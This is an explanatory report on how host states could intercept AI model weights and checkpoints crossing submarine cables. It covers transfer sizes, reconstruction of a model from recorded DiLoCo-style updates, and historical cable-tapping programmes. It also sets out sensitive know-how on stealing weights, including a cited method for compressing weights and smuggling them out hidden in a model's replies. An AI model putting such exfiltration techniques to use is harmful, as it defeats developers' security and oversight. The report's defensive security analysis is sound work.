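# Intercepting AI model checkpoints in transit over international links and submarine cables

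## What is sent between sites and the route it takes

A large trained AI model is stored as a set of files of numbers. Some developers train a model in one country and run it in another, or spread the training over several countries, so they have to send these files across borders. Between continents, the files almost always travel by submarine cable. Tim Stronge, head of research at the cable-data firm TeleGeography, told the US House of Representatives that cables carry over 99% of intercontinental data (Stronge, 2025, *Opening Statement of Tim Stronge*). Many of the states where cables come ashore have laws or agencies that allow them to intercept communications. The host state, meaning the country that contains an offshore data centre or the landing station that serves it, might therefore copy a model as it passes. Whether the copy would be useful depends largely on encryption.

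### Weights, checkpoints and optimizer state

The most important numbers are the weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organisation RAND, singles them out as the part of an AI system most worth guarding, because they condense the computing power, data and research that went into training. A thief who has the weights can skip all of that. According to the report, the thief then needs only enough computing power to run the model, which costs little compared with training it, and the architecture, which is the layout of the network the weights fit into. The architecture is a smaller secret that more employees know, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

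A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during or after training. A checkpoint meant for resuming training must hold more than the weights. The usual training methods also keep running averages that record how each weight has been changing, and often a second copy of the weights at higher precision. Together these make up the optimizer state. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026), a study of checkpointing from Argonne National Laboratory and the Rochester Institute of Technology, measured 13 gigabytes of weights and 82 gigabytes of optimizer state for a model with 7 billion weights. Most of that ratio arises because the working copy takes two bytes per weight, while two averages and a higher-precision copy, at four bytes each, take twelve. Training cannot resume properly without the optimizer state, but running the model does not require it.

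A full checkpoint would therefore give an eavesdropper more than the weights alone. A thief could use it to continue training where the developer stopped. It often contains the weights twice, and it also includes configuration data and other bookkeeping that probably reveal part of the architecture. However, training software splits a checkpoint among the machines that produced it, so whoever records the transfer has to collect the pieces and reassemble them. In Maurya and colleagues' measurements, the checkpoint of a 7-billion-weight model consisted of 156 separate files.

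### Why the files cross a border

In the simplest case, a developer finishes a model in its home country and sends it to a data centre abroad that will answer customers' requests. This requires sending only the weights, once for each release or update, so an interceptor who starts recording a week late has to wait for the next version.

Backup and resumption involve larger files and more frequent transfers. Training runs often fail. Maurya and colleagues cite the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 16,000 processors for 54 days with a failure every 2.8 hours. Engineers also go back to an earlier checkpoint when training becomes unstable. Most checkpoints stay close to the machines that made them so that training can restart quickly. Developers send one across a border to keep a backup at a second site or to move a half-finished run to wherever processors are free. Each transfer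 also leaves another copy to protect, and RAND names leftover training checkpoints among the copies that security teams tend to forget.

Links carry the most traffic when a single training run is spread over several sites, because the sites have to keep their copies of the model in agreement. *ScaleAcross* (2026), a study of networks for such runs, describes two arrangements. In one, each site sends its gradients (the corrections it has computed for the weights) to a central server and fetches updated weights in return. In the other, the sites exchange gradients directly. Traffic recorded from the first arrangement contains complete models, while traffic from the second contains only corrections, which would presumably be most useful to someone who already had a copy of the model to apply them to.

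Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, trained one model on three public supercomputers, Snellius, LUMI and Frontier, on two continents and up to 7,400 km apart. Each site trained alone for a fixed number of steps (100 by default), then uploaded the difference between its weights and the shared model. A server averaged the differences and sent out a new shared model for the next round. Every message was as large as the model's weights. A 20,000-step run at the default setting takes about 200 rounds, so an eavesdropper on one site's connection would have had about 200 chances to collect a whole model, each slightly better trained than the one before. Sites can also train for longer between uploads. In the team's timing tests, a round lasted about six minutes at 100 steps and about an hour at 2,000.

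It is harder to say how far this describes the leading developers. The model in the three-site run had only 0.6 billion weights, and it predicted unseen text worse than one trained at a single site (a perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2, where lower is better). Palanciyan and colleagues regard the method as a way for academics to pool scattered computing time, not as a competitive way to train. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) gives two larger examples: INTELLECT-1, a model of ten billion weights trained across three continents, and Gemini, which Google has said it trained in multiple data centres, though these may have been in the same country. For the most capable models, it is safer to assume that what crosses a sea is a model being delivered to a serving site or, occasionally, a checkpoint being moved. Synchronization between sites becomes more likely as training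 runs outgrow single sites.

### From storage at home to an accelerator abroad

A finished model bound for an overseas serving site starts on a storage system, where it should already be encrypted. RAND recommends encrypting stored weights even at the most basic level of security. To send the file, a server normally reads and decrypts it, which briefly leaves the weights unencrypted in the server's memory. The developer can avoid this by sending the file still encrypted and supplying the key separately.

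The file then crosses the home site to its boundary. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, management and access. The access zone connects the data centre to outside networks. An inline encryptor at the boundary encrypts everything that leaves on a link, so from there onwards the file should be unreadable to anyone without the key. Between the server and the boundary, the weights travel unencrypted unless the sending and receiving servers have also encrypted their own connection.

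Land fibre, often owned by a telecoms carrier, takes the signal to a landing station on the coast, the building where a submarine cable comes ashore and joins the land network. Equipment there sends the traffic into the cable as pulses of laser light. Stronge describes the cable as glass strands about as thick as a human hair inside layers of metal and plastic. In Stronge's account, it is about as wide as a garden hose in deep water, and near the shore it has extra steel wire and is often buried one to three metres deep. On long routes the light would fade before it arrived, so manufacturers build in repeaters, which are sealed amplifiers spaced along the seabed. Repeaters strengthen the light without decrypting the data it carries.

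At the far end, a second landing station in the host state takes the traffic off the cable, and more land fibre carries it to the data centre. The encryptor at the site's boundary decrypts it. The file goes into storage, where the operator should encrypt it again, and then into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised processors that run the model. It has to be in usable form there, and RAND notes that the contents of working memory are usually unencrypted. Confidential computing, a family of hardware features that keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a protected part of the processor, would narrow this gap, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

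When the weights are encrypted in transit, they are exposed at the two ends but not along the thousands of kilometres between them. RAND's recommendations cover what developers should do, so they don't show whether developers actually encrypt weights in transit. Synchronized training also exposes the weights in a third place, because the server that averages the sites' contributions must be able to read them.

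A developer can buy capacity on submarine cables in several ways. With shared capacity, its data is mixed with other customers' data. A customer can also lease a wavelength, which is one colour of light in a fibre and carries its own data channel, often at 100 to 800 gigabits a second. That customer has the channel to itself, while other customers use the other wavelengths in the same fibre. A customer with a fibre pair, which has one fibre for each direction, gets every wavelength. Owning the whole cable is the most expensive option. A "dedicated link" is any wavelength, fibre pair or whole cable reserved for one customer.

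Cable ownership does not always fit these categories. Telecoms carriers traditionally built cables as consortia, and Charukeshi Bhatt, an analyst at Carnegie India, notes that consortium members decide jointly on the number of fibre pairs, the landing sites and the local partners who handle the landing. Large technology companies have since become major builders, and Stronge reports that a handful of content providers now use 74% of the world's international capacity. But he compares their cables to a condominium, because the main owner sells spare fibre pairs to others or swaps them. A dedicated link keeps other customers' traffic out of the channel, but it does not by itself encrypt data, and it still ends in a landing station.

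### Kinds of attack, and who can mount them

Passive interception means copying traffic without changing it. RAND lists taps on the internet backbone among 38 ways to steal weights. It notes that a tap may be the entire attack if it captures the weights in transit, or one step in a longer operation if it captures a password or key. The data arrive intact, so they show no sign of having been copied, and the attacker can keep the recording for years.

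To tamper with a transfer, an attacker must be in its path while it is under way and either alter the traffic or impersonate one end to the other. A successful impostor can get the sender to encrypt the file to a key the impostor holds. Tampering is riskier than listening because a failed check at either end may alert the developer, and it cannot be done once the transfer has finished.

An attacker can avoid the cable altogether by compromising an endpoint, a machine that holds the unencrypted weights or the keys, through a software flaw, a bribed employee or physical entry. A host state has unusual advantages here. RAND notes that on the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country. RAND also warns that encryption alone will not stop an intruder with physical access, who can plant a device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the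 data.

These attacks become more dangerous in combination. Weights are ordinarily hard to steal because they are so large. RAND expects the size of frontier models to make an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block, and recommends hardware limits on how fast data can leave a secure system. But if a developer sends encrypted weights over a tapped cable, the attacker can copy them there and then needs only the key. A key may be only 32 bytes long, so it could escape through a leak far too slow to carry a model. RAND makes a similar point about attacks that read faint electrical or acoustic emissions from equipment. Many experts think these attacks cannot extract a full set of weights, but they can extract keys.

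RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities, from OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should withstand it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reproduce the definitions:

| Attacker | Comparable effort | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
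| OC2: professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND includes the interception of communication infrastructure, and legal cover for the people who do it, only in its definitions of OC4 and OC5. It recommends encryption in transit from SL2 upward, starting as a basic precaution against much weaker opponents. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of its experts thought SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

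A host state does not fit this scale well, because the scale assumes that skill, money and access rise together. Most of RAND's analysis concerns foreign states stealing weights in secret, but RAND concedes that organisations will find protection significantly harder where the local intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. A developer with an offshore site may put itself in that position. The host may be a small country with few codebreakers, well short of OC5 in most respects, and still be able to enter a landing station with a court order. A state can have access to a cable without being able to decrypt its traffic, or the reverse, so the risk to a model in transit depends on both capabilities.

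## Calculations from training practice: how much a link reveals

If a host state can copy and read a developer's traffic, what it learns depends on what the developer sends and how often. A finished model may cross a cable once, in less than a minute. A training run shared between sites can keep a link busy for weeks, with data that mean little until combined with an earlier copy of the model. Published training practice is enough to estimate the size of these transfers.

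### A model of one trillion parameters

Developers commonly store each of a model's parameters, or weights, in a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters therefore take up 2 terabytes (TB).

A full training checkpoint, including the optimizer state, takes 14 bytes per parameter, or about 14 TB for a model with one trillion parameters. This assumes training with Adam, the usual method, and the mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers that *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes as standard. The checkpoint that Maurya and colleagues measured works out to 13.6 bytes per parameter.

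Dividing these sizes by the link's speed gives the shortest possible transfer time. The last three rows of the table are for messages that sites exchange during shared training, explained below.

| What crosses the link | Size | At 10 Gb/s | At 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 280 seconds |
| Gradients or update, 32-bit | 4 TB | 53 minutes | 80 seconds |
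| Update, 8-bit | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Update, compressed 146 times | 27 GB | 22 seconds | about half a second |

Real transfers run slower than a link's full capacity. Fang, Stitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Systems Engineering Report*, give a rate of about 84 Gb/s for encrypted data on a 100 Gb/s transcontinental link and argue that storage and servers limit transfers more than the network does. The lead author works for Zettar, which sells data-transfer software, so this rate is probably close to the best case. At the same fraction of capacity, the weights would take 32 minutes to transfer over a 10 Gb/s link.

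A slow transfer forces the interceptor to record for longer at a lower rate, but it doesn't protect the model, because the same bytes still cross the link.

### Deliveries, checkpoints and gradients

If a developer sends the weights only once, an eavesdropper has one chance to record them. Recording all 2 TB in readable form captures the whole model. Half the weights would be far less than half as useful, because every answer passes through all the layers of the network.

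Repeated transfers give an eavesdropper more chances to capture a checkpoint. If a developer sent one home every day of a 90-day run, 1,260 TB would cross the link, but the eavesdropper would need only one checkpoint, preferably the last. If they missed that one, the previous day's checkpoint would have only one day less training.

When sites exchange gradients after every step, they send much more data, and each message reveals less. Miahi and Belilovsky put the gradients of a 32-billion-parameter model at 128 GB, or four bytes per parameter. At that rate, the trillion-parameter model would produce 4 TB per step. Sending the gradients one way for 90,000 steps, a plausible length for a run, would take 83 days over a 400 Gb/s link and nine years over a 10 Gb/s link. Developers are therefore unlikely to train this way across an ocean unless they have far more capacity or compress the gradients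 heavily.

An eavesdropper would also struggle to use what it recorded. A gradient gives only the direction in which a weight should change, and Adam rescales it using its running averages. To turn gradients into weights, the eavesdropper would need a full checkpoint, the training settings and the combined gradients of every later step. It would also have to repeat the arithmetic closely enough to keep rounding errors from accumulating.

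### DiLoCo and reconstruction from updates

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to train over poor connections. Their method, from Google DeepMind, uses the same rounds of separate training and averaging as the three-supercomputer run by Palanciyan and colleagues. At the start of round *t*, every site has the same shared weights, θ(t−1). Site *i* trains on its own data and arrives at slightly different weights, θᵢ(t). The sites then average their differences from the starting point:

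Δ(t) = average over all sites of [θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)]

An "outer" optimizer uses this average to produce the next shared weights, and every site restarts from them. In the simplest version, it subtracts a fixed multiple, α, of the average:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − αΔ(t)

Douillard and colleagues used eight workers that communicated every 500 steps and reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of computation. Their largest model had only 400 million parameters. If the trillion-parameter model also communicated every 500 steps, its 90,000 steps would require 180 exchanges instead of 90,000, and the time spent sending data at 400 Gb/s would fall from 83 days to four hours. Low-communication training thus makes it practical to spread a run across an ocean, which creates traffic that a host state could intercept.

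The traffic is also easier to use than ordinary gradients. Suppose an eavesdropper obtains one snapshot of the shared weights, θ(s), and records every averaged update after it. Applying the rule repeatedly gives:

θ(t) = θ(s) − α[Δ(s+1) + Δ(s+2) + … + Δ(t)]

The result is the developer's current model, apart from rounding. The eavesdropper needs no training data and almost no computing power, because the sites have already done the training and the updates contain its results. Without a snapshot, the same recording shows how far the weights have moved but not where they started, unless training began from a public model.

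If the eavesdropper misses one update, its copy stays wrong by α times that update. Later updates don't repair the error, because the sites calculated them from the correct weights. Nor does the error grow under the simple rule. But DiLoCo normally uses momentum, which carries part of each update into later rounds. Miahi and Belilovsky give the standard form:

m(t) = μm(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α[μm(t) + Δ(t)]

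Here *m* is the accumulated momentum, μ is 0.9 and α is 0.7. A missed update now causes an error in the copy in every later round. The error starts at 1.33 times the missing update and grows towards α/(1−μ), or seven times. For the same reason, a snapshot taken in the middle of a run must include *m*, which a copy of the weights alone does not.

An error equivalent to seven updates out of several hundred would probably leave the eavesdropper with a somewhat worse but still usable model, particularly late in training, when the changes are small. The eavesdropper can also start afresh whenever a complete copy crosses the link, for instance when a new site joins. Recording both directions of one site's connection may be enough, because each site must receive either the average or every other site's contributions.

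*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a newer version in which sites send pieces of the weights themselves. A central machine collects one piece of the model from each group of processors, merges the versions and sends the merged piece back. In the team's setup it handles one piece per step, so a full cycle takes as many steps as there are pieces. An eavesdropper on such a link could get the complete model from one full cycle without needing a snapshot, though some pieces would be a few steps older than others. A piece missed in one cycle would be sent again in the next.

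The team adopted this design to cope with hardware failures. In its simulation of a run on 2.4 million chips, each chip failed once a year on average. Conventional training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for training split among 16 independent groups. Developers may therefore adopt such methods for reasons unrelated to distance, and later find it easy to place the groups in different countries.

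### What runs across countries have sent

INTELLECT-1 is the clearest example of DiLoCo across borders. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the ten-billion-parameter model was trained over 42 days in five countries. Up to 14 groups of processors took part at once, each working alone for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, before exchanging updates reduced to 8 bits per parameter. The exchange took a median of 103 seconds when all the sites were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when sites in Asia joined as well. The run lasted roughly 93,000 steps, which implies about 930 exchanges. New sites joined every few days, and each downloaded a full checkpoint from an existing participant within 30 to 60 minutes.

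The team encrypted this traffic by connecting all the machines through a virtual private network (VPN), a set of encrypted tunnels over the ordinary internet, based on the WireGuard protocol. It used the VPN mainly because its communication software required a private network, and it describes the encryption as an added benefit. The VPN became a bottleneck, especially between continents, and Jaghouar and colleagues thought that software working over public internet addresses would be faster. They don't blame encryption itself, since the VPN service also routed some of the traffic through its own infrastructure. Still, a developer in their position has a commercial reason to drop the VPN, which protects the traffic from eavesdroppers.

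The training run in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) had a different pattern because it used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a checker scores its answers, and the trainer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. A trusted cluster did the training, and volunteers around the world generated the answers. The volunteers needed fresh weights, so the cluster repeatedly broadcast the entire 32-billion-parameter model (62 GB) through relay servers. A broadcast took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. At that speed, the trillion-parameter model would take seven and a half hours.

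Each broadcast contained a complete model, so one readable recording would have been enough to obtain it. The relays used HTTP, the protocol of ordinary websites, which can run with or without encryption. In its account of the relay network, the team describes a firewall, request limits and checksums, but does not mention encrypting the broadcasts. A firewall controls who may connect to a relay, and a checksum lets volunteers detect a damaged file, but neither stops someone on the route from reading the file.

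Later systems send much less. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights stay identical from one reinforcement-learning step to the next. The trainer adjusts them, but most adjustments are too small to change the value once it is rounded to 16 bits. Their software therefore sends only the weights that changed. In a 7-billion-parameter run over the public internet, the average update was 108 MB instead of 14 GB, and the receivers reconstructed the trainer's 16-bit weights exactly. At the same ratio, an update to the trillion-parameter model would be about 15 GB.

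An eavesdropper on this system would again need a starting copy, but a missed update would damage that copy less than in DiLoCo. The messages contain the new values of the changed weights rather than the amounts to add or subtract, so a weight the eavesdropper missed stays out of date only until its next new value crosses the link.

The largest run of this group is Covenant-72B, a model of 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) let anyone with enough hardware join, and in *Covenant-72B* they describe it as the largest collaborative run yet over the internet. Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in its update. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position, which made the update about 146 times smaller than at full precision. This compression doesn't hinder reconstruction, because the participants apply only the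 compressed updates, and anyone who collects the same updates can calculate the same model. Lidin and colleagues used the simple outer rule, without momentum, and report only one change to α, from 1 to 0.65 late in training.

Participants put their updates in online storage run by Cloudflare, at locations visible to everyone in the run, and downloaded the others' updates from there. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), an earlier account of the compression method, describes the same route for an 8-billion-parameter model. Encrypting the connection to such a store would not have kept the model from a determined outsider, who could have joined the run. The trainer also cannot choose the route, because the storage company decides where copies go. One update may cross several cables on its way to different participants.

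Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. It scored lower than Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Training over ordinary internet links can therefore produce a competent model, though one far behind the leading systems of 2026.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

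All of these runs come from groups that publish their weights and so had little reason to hide them in transit. Their choices are therefore weak evidence about companies that keep weights secret. If INTELLECT-2's broadcasts were unencrypted, an eavesdropper would have gained only early access to a model that anyone could soon download.

Google has disclosed more that is relevant to closed models. Its statement about training Gemini in multiple data centres leaves open whether any traffic crossed a border. It has also published a detailed method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, but this doesn't establish which of Google's models use the method or where the processors are. The failure tests simulated millions of chips, but the team physically used only thousands.

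When a company announces that it is serving a model in a new region, it is hard to tell whether it has sent the weights there or is forwarding customers' requests to servers at home. Even if an overseas deployment is confirmed, the weights' route, their format, and where they were encrypted and decrypted may remain unknown. The calculations for the trillion-parameter model therefore describe what a link could expose, not what any particular laboratory sends.

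### Compressing stolen weights

The size of a model is a real obstacle for some thieves. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied an intruder who has broken into a server that answers customers' requests. The intruder can read the weights but must smuggle them out inside the model's normal replies, to accounts it controls. They estimate the time this takes, in days, as:

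T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

*M* is the model's size in bits and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the amount of data each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of each reply that can hide stolen data. Brown and colleagues assume up to 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of up to one tenth, and a 0.1% chance of detection each day.

With their figures for text-only replies, an intruder would need about nine years to extract the uncompressed trillion-parameter model and would have a 4% chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the model to 1.15 bits per parameter would cut the time to eight months and raise the chance of success to 79%. Adding one image a day to each account's replies would cut the time to less than five days.

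The figure of 1.15 bits comes from an experiment on Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model. Brown and colleagues grouped similar weights, replaced each group with a shared approximation, and then retrained the damaged model on one billion tokens (word fragments), about 0.01% of its original training data. Its MMLU score fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold. Thieves can accept this damage because they have time to repair the model afterwards, whereas ordinary compression must leave a model ready to run.

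Results for larger models are less certain. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, but the team gave it only a twentieth as much retraining, so the comparison does not show that larger models compress worse. The claim that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160-fold is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals. The team didn't run full evaluations of the compressed model, so it hasn't shown that a model stolen this way would work.

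Compression matters much less to a state that already copies a whole link. The developer is sending the weights, so the state adds no outgoing traffic and doesn't have to get them past the developer's monitoring. At 400 Gb/s, the transfer takes 40 seconds, compared with years for Brown and colleagues' intruder. The state couldn't compress an encrypted recording anyway, because well-encrypted data look random and random data can't be compressed. It must keep all 2 TB until it has the key, and by then saving a terabyte or two of storage is of little value.

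If a short course of training can repair weights that a thief has deliberately degraded, it might also repair an intercepted copy with missing pieces or a missed DiLoCo update, though Brown and colleagues did not test that kind of damage. The paper also notes that developers themselves commonly serve models compressed to a half or a quarter of full size. A delivery of the trillion-parameter model might then be 1 TB or 500 GB, which would shorten the transfer and give the eavesdropper a copy that is already cheaper to run.

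Not all defences against the intruder work on a tapped link. A cap on outbound data slows someone smuggling weights through customer replies, but a link meant for moving models has to let weights through. The same paper tests training a model so that its weights compress poorly, which doesn't hinder someone who records them at full size. Its watermarking method is more useful. The developer hides a short code in the weights that records when and where a copy came from, so giving each overseas delivery its own code could later show which one leaked. The code survived a small amount of further training, but Brown and colleagues did not test it against a thief trying to remove it.

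## Leaked documents and official findings on cable interception

A state needs access to a cable to copy a model from it. Intelligence agencies have had such access since at least the 1970s, and a good deal is now public about how they got it. Some of the evidence comes from court rulings and official inquiries. Much of the rest comes from files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave to journalists in 2013. Governments mostly refuse to confirm these files.

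| Programme | Where the copying took place | Who allowed it | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy Bells | Soviet copper cable on the seabed | Nobody | A spy trial and interviews |
| AT&T splitter room | Carrier's building in San Francisco | The carrier | A technician's testimony and company papers |
| Upstream | US internet backbone | Carriers, under legal orders | Declassified ruling and oversight report |
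| Tempora | Cables landing in the UK | Carriers, under warrants and secret agreements | Leaked documents |
| Danish–NSA partnership | Cables passing through Denmark | Danish military intelligence | Journalists' confidential sources |
| MUSCULAR | Google's and Yahoo's private links | Probably a carrier | Leaked documents |
| Salt Typhoon | Routers inside carriers | Nobody | Statements by US and allied agencies |

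### From the seabed to the carrier's building

Operation Ivy Bells is the best-known seabed tap. In the early 1970s, a US Navy submarine located a Soviet military cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, and divers attached a device to the outside that recorded the signals electromagnetically, without piercing the cable. Submarines returned periodically to collect the tapes. The Soviet navy sent much of the traffic unencrypted, apparently because it thought nobody could reach the cable. The operation ended in 1981, after Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, sold the secret to the Soviet Union. He was convicted of espionage in a US court in 1986. The main public evidence comes from his case and journalists' interviews with people involved, and it does not show how much the Navy recorded.

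The method would not transfer directly to a modern cable because it relied on the field around a copper wire carrying current. Collecting the tapes by submarine would also be far harder today. A single 400 Gb/s wavelength can carry about 130 petabytes in a month, so a seabed recorder would have to discard nearly all of it or wait for one particular transfer.

An agency that taps a cable on land has electricity, space and a connection to send the data home. *Collect it all*, a study of the leaks by the British digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, cites a report for the European Parliament that described clandestine NSA and British taps on submarine cables. The study concludes that arrangements with telecoms companies have largely replaced these taps.

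In 2006, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, disclosed that the company had installed optical splitters on internet links in one of its San Francisco buildings. The splitters sent part of the light in each fibre on to its destination and the rest to a locked room. Klein supplied company documents describing the installation, which are good evidence that AT&T copied all the traffic on these links, but he could not see what the NSA kept. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, sued AT&T. Congress gave the carriers retroactive immunity in 2008, and the courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the copying had been legal.

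The public record is much firmer for Upstream, the NSA's name for collecting communications as they cross the internet backbone in the United States. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government body, described the program in a 2014 report based on classified briefings and confirmed that the NSA relies on compelled assistance from the companies that run the backbone. In a 2011 opinion that the government later declassified, Judge John Bates of the US surveillance court wrote that the NSA collected more than 250 million internet communications a year under the law that authorizes Upstream, about 9% of them through Upstream. That total counts only what the NSA acquired after filtering. The filters must examine far more traffic than they keep, so the total is a poor guide to how much the NSA could copy.

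It can be hard to tell whether a company is helping an intelligence agency willingly or under compulsion. The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post, by The Washington Post* collects the newspaper's award-winning articles on the Snowden files, several of them by the reporter Barton Gellman and the security researcher Ashkan Soltani. One describes STORMBREW, an Upstream programme that relied on two companies with cover names. The companies ran the interception equipment themselves and, according to an NSA site inventory, the agency "asks nicely" when it wants the settings changed. Another article traces the NSA's alliances with as many as 100 trusted US companies back to the 1970s.

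### Tempora

Britain is a natural place to intercept cables because so many land there. *Enemies of the Internet 2014* (2014), by the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, counts 49. Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the NSA's British counterpart, used a system code-named Tempora to copy and briefly store the cables' traffic. Tempora began full operation in 2011 after three years of trials.

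According to Open Rights Group, GCHQ had secret agreements with companies that gave it at least 114 access points to 63 undersea cables or landing stations. The agreements obliged the companies to install equipment that duplicated the traffic. The German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* named seven of the companies, including BT, Vodafone Cable, Verizon Business and Level 3. Vodafone, which had taken over Cable & Wireless, one of the most heavily involved companies, said it merely complied with lawful warrants.

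Some of the leaked documents suggest that a cable's owner need not be involved. GCHQ got access to a cable between Denmark and Poland through BT, which only held rights to capacity on it. In another operation, INCENSER, GCHQ tapped cables belonging to the Indian company Reliance Globalcom with the help of Cable & Wireless, which brought them ashore in Cornwall. If the documents are accurate, a developer could buy a fibre pair from a trustworthy owner and still have its traffic intercepted with the help of the company that handles the landing.

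The scale of Tempora is harder to establish. *The Snowden Allegations*, an annex to a 2015 report by David Anderson, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, gives a figure of 46 cables in 2012. Open Rights Group gives 46 channels of 10 Gb/s each. These are probably two readings of the same leaked figure, but they differ greatly because one cable carries many channels. If the figure refers to channels, Tempora could take in 460 Gb/s in total, slightly more than one 400 Gb/s wavelength carries today. Reporters Without Borders says that 7 TB a day passed through Bude, the main British site, and calls this a tenth of the world's internet traffic. That share can't be right, since a single 10 Gb/s channel can carry 7 TB in an hour and a half.

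In 2010, according to Open Rights Group, GCHQ could access 592 channels but send back only about a tenth of their capacity for analysis. Tempora dealt with this limit by storing data near the point of collection. According to claims summarised by Anderson, the system kept content for three days and metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, for up to 30 days. Analysts could search the store afterwards and save what they wanted.

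The first step was to discard bulky traffic that seemed to have little intelligence value, such as video and file-sharing downloads. Open Rights Group reports that about 30% of the traffic remained. If the 46 channels were full, three days of the remaining content would have come to about 4.5 petabytes. The trillion-parameter model's 2 TB of weights would have taken up less than a two-thousandth of that, so storage would not have been a problem. But a general-purpose filter might well have discarded the weights as another large download.

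A state that wanted the weights would therefore have to configure the system to keep them, and Tempora could apparently be configured this way. Anderson notes that it selected some data by type of technology or by block of internet addresses, and that it kept VPN traffic even though it was encrypted. According to Open Rights Group, some of GCHQ's equipment could also insert data into the stream, which would allow tampering and impersonation.

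### Denmark's partnership with the NSA

In 2021, the Danish broadcaster DR and newsrooms in several other countries reported that the NSA had used cables passing through Denmark to spy on politicians and officials in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway, including Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor. DR's sources described a secret internal investigation by Denmark's military intelligence service, known as Operation Dunhammer. They said that the service had given the NSA access to the cables, and that the NSA had searched the traffic for the targets' telephone numbers between 2012 and 2014.

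This evidence is weaker than a leaked document, because readers have to rely on DR's judgement of its confidential sources. The Danish government has not confirmed the spying. An oversight body publicly criticised the intelligence service in 2020, and the government suspended the service's head. A commission of inquiry rejected the main criticisms in 2021 but did not publish its full report.

If DR's account is right, Denmark let a more capable partner use its location, and the partner then used it against Denmark's neighbours. A developer assessing a host state would also have to consider that state's intelligence partners. Britain and the United States have a similar relationship. Open Rights Group's *Global surveillance* (2020) finds that the US spent about $192 million between 2011 and 2013 on collaborations that gave it access to cables through other countries and foreign partners.

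### MUSCULAR

MUSCULAR is the closest precedent for intercepting a model in transit, because it targeted private links between a company's own data centres. Gellman and Soltani revealed it in the *Washington Post* in October 2013. The Tico Times' *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013) reproduces an early version of their article.

Google and Yahoo kept data centres on four continents synchronized, much as an AI developer synchronizes training sites. Yahoo sometimes sent entire email archives, with years of messages and attachments, from one data centre to another. Each company had reportedly bought or leased thousands of miles of fibre for its exclusive use, and people inside the companies told the *Post* that they had reason to think these networks were safe. EFF thought this was probably why the companies had left the data unencrypted.

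A slide titled "Google Cloud Exploitation" included a hand-drawn sketch of the public internet meeting Google's internal network. A note marked where Google added and removed encryption. Google encrypted its connections with users but decrypted the data on arrival and sent it between data centres in readable form, so the NSA and GCHQ did not need to break any encryption to read it.

According to Gellman and Soltani, the NSA and GCHQ copied entire data flows. GCHQ first put everything into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. NSA software then unpacked the companies' internal data formats, and filters selected what the agency wanted and dropped the rest, such as pages that Google's web crawler had collected for its search engine. British operators allowed the NSA to supply 100,000 search terms.

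The NSA's headquarters received 181,280,466 new records in the 30 days before 9 January 2013, or about 70 every second, according to an agency document of that date. The records ranged from metadata to text, audio and video, so the count can't be converted into terabytes. It also covers only what passed the filters, and the agencies had copied far more than that.

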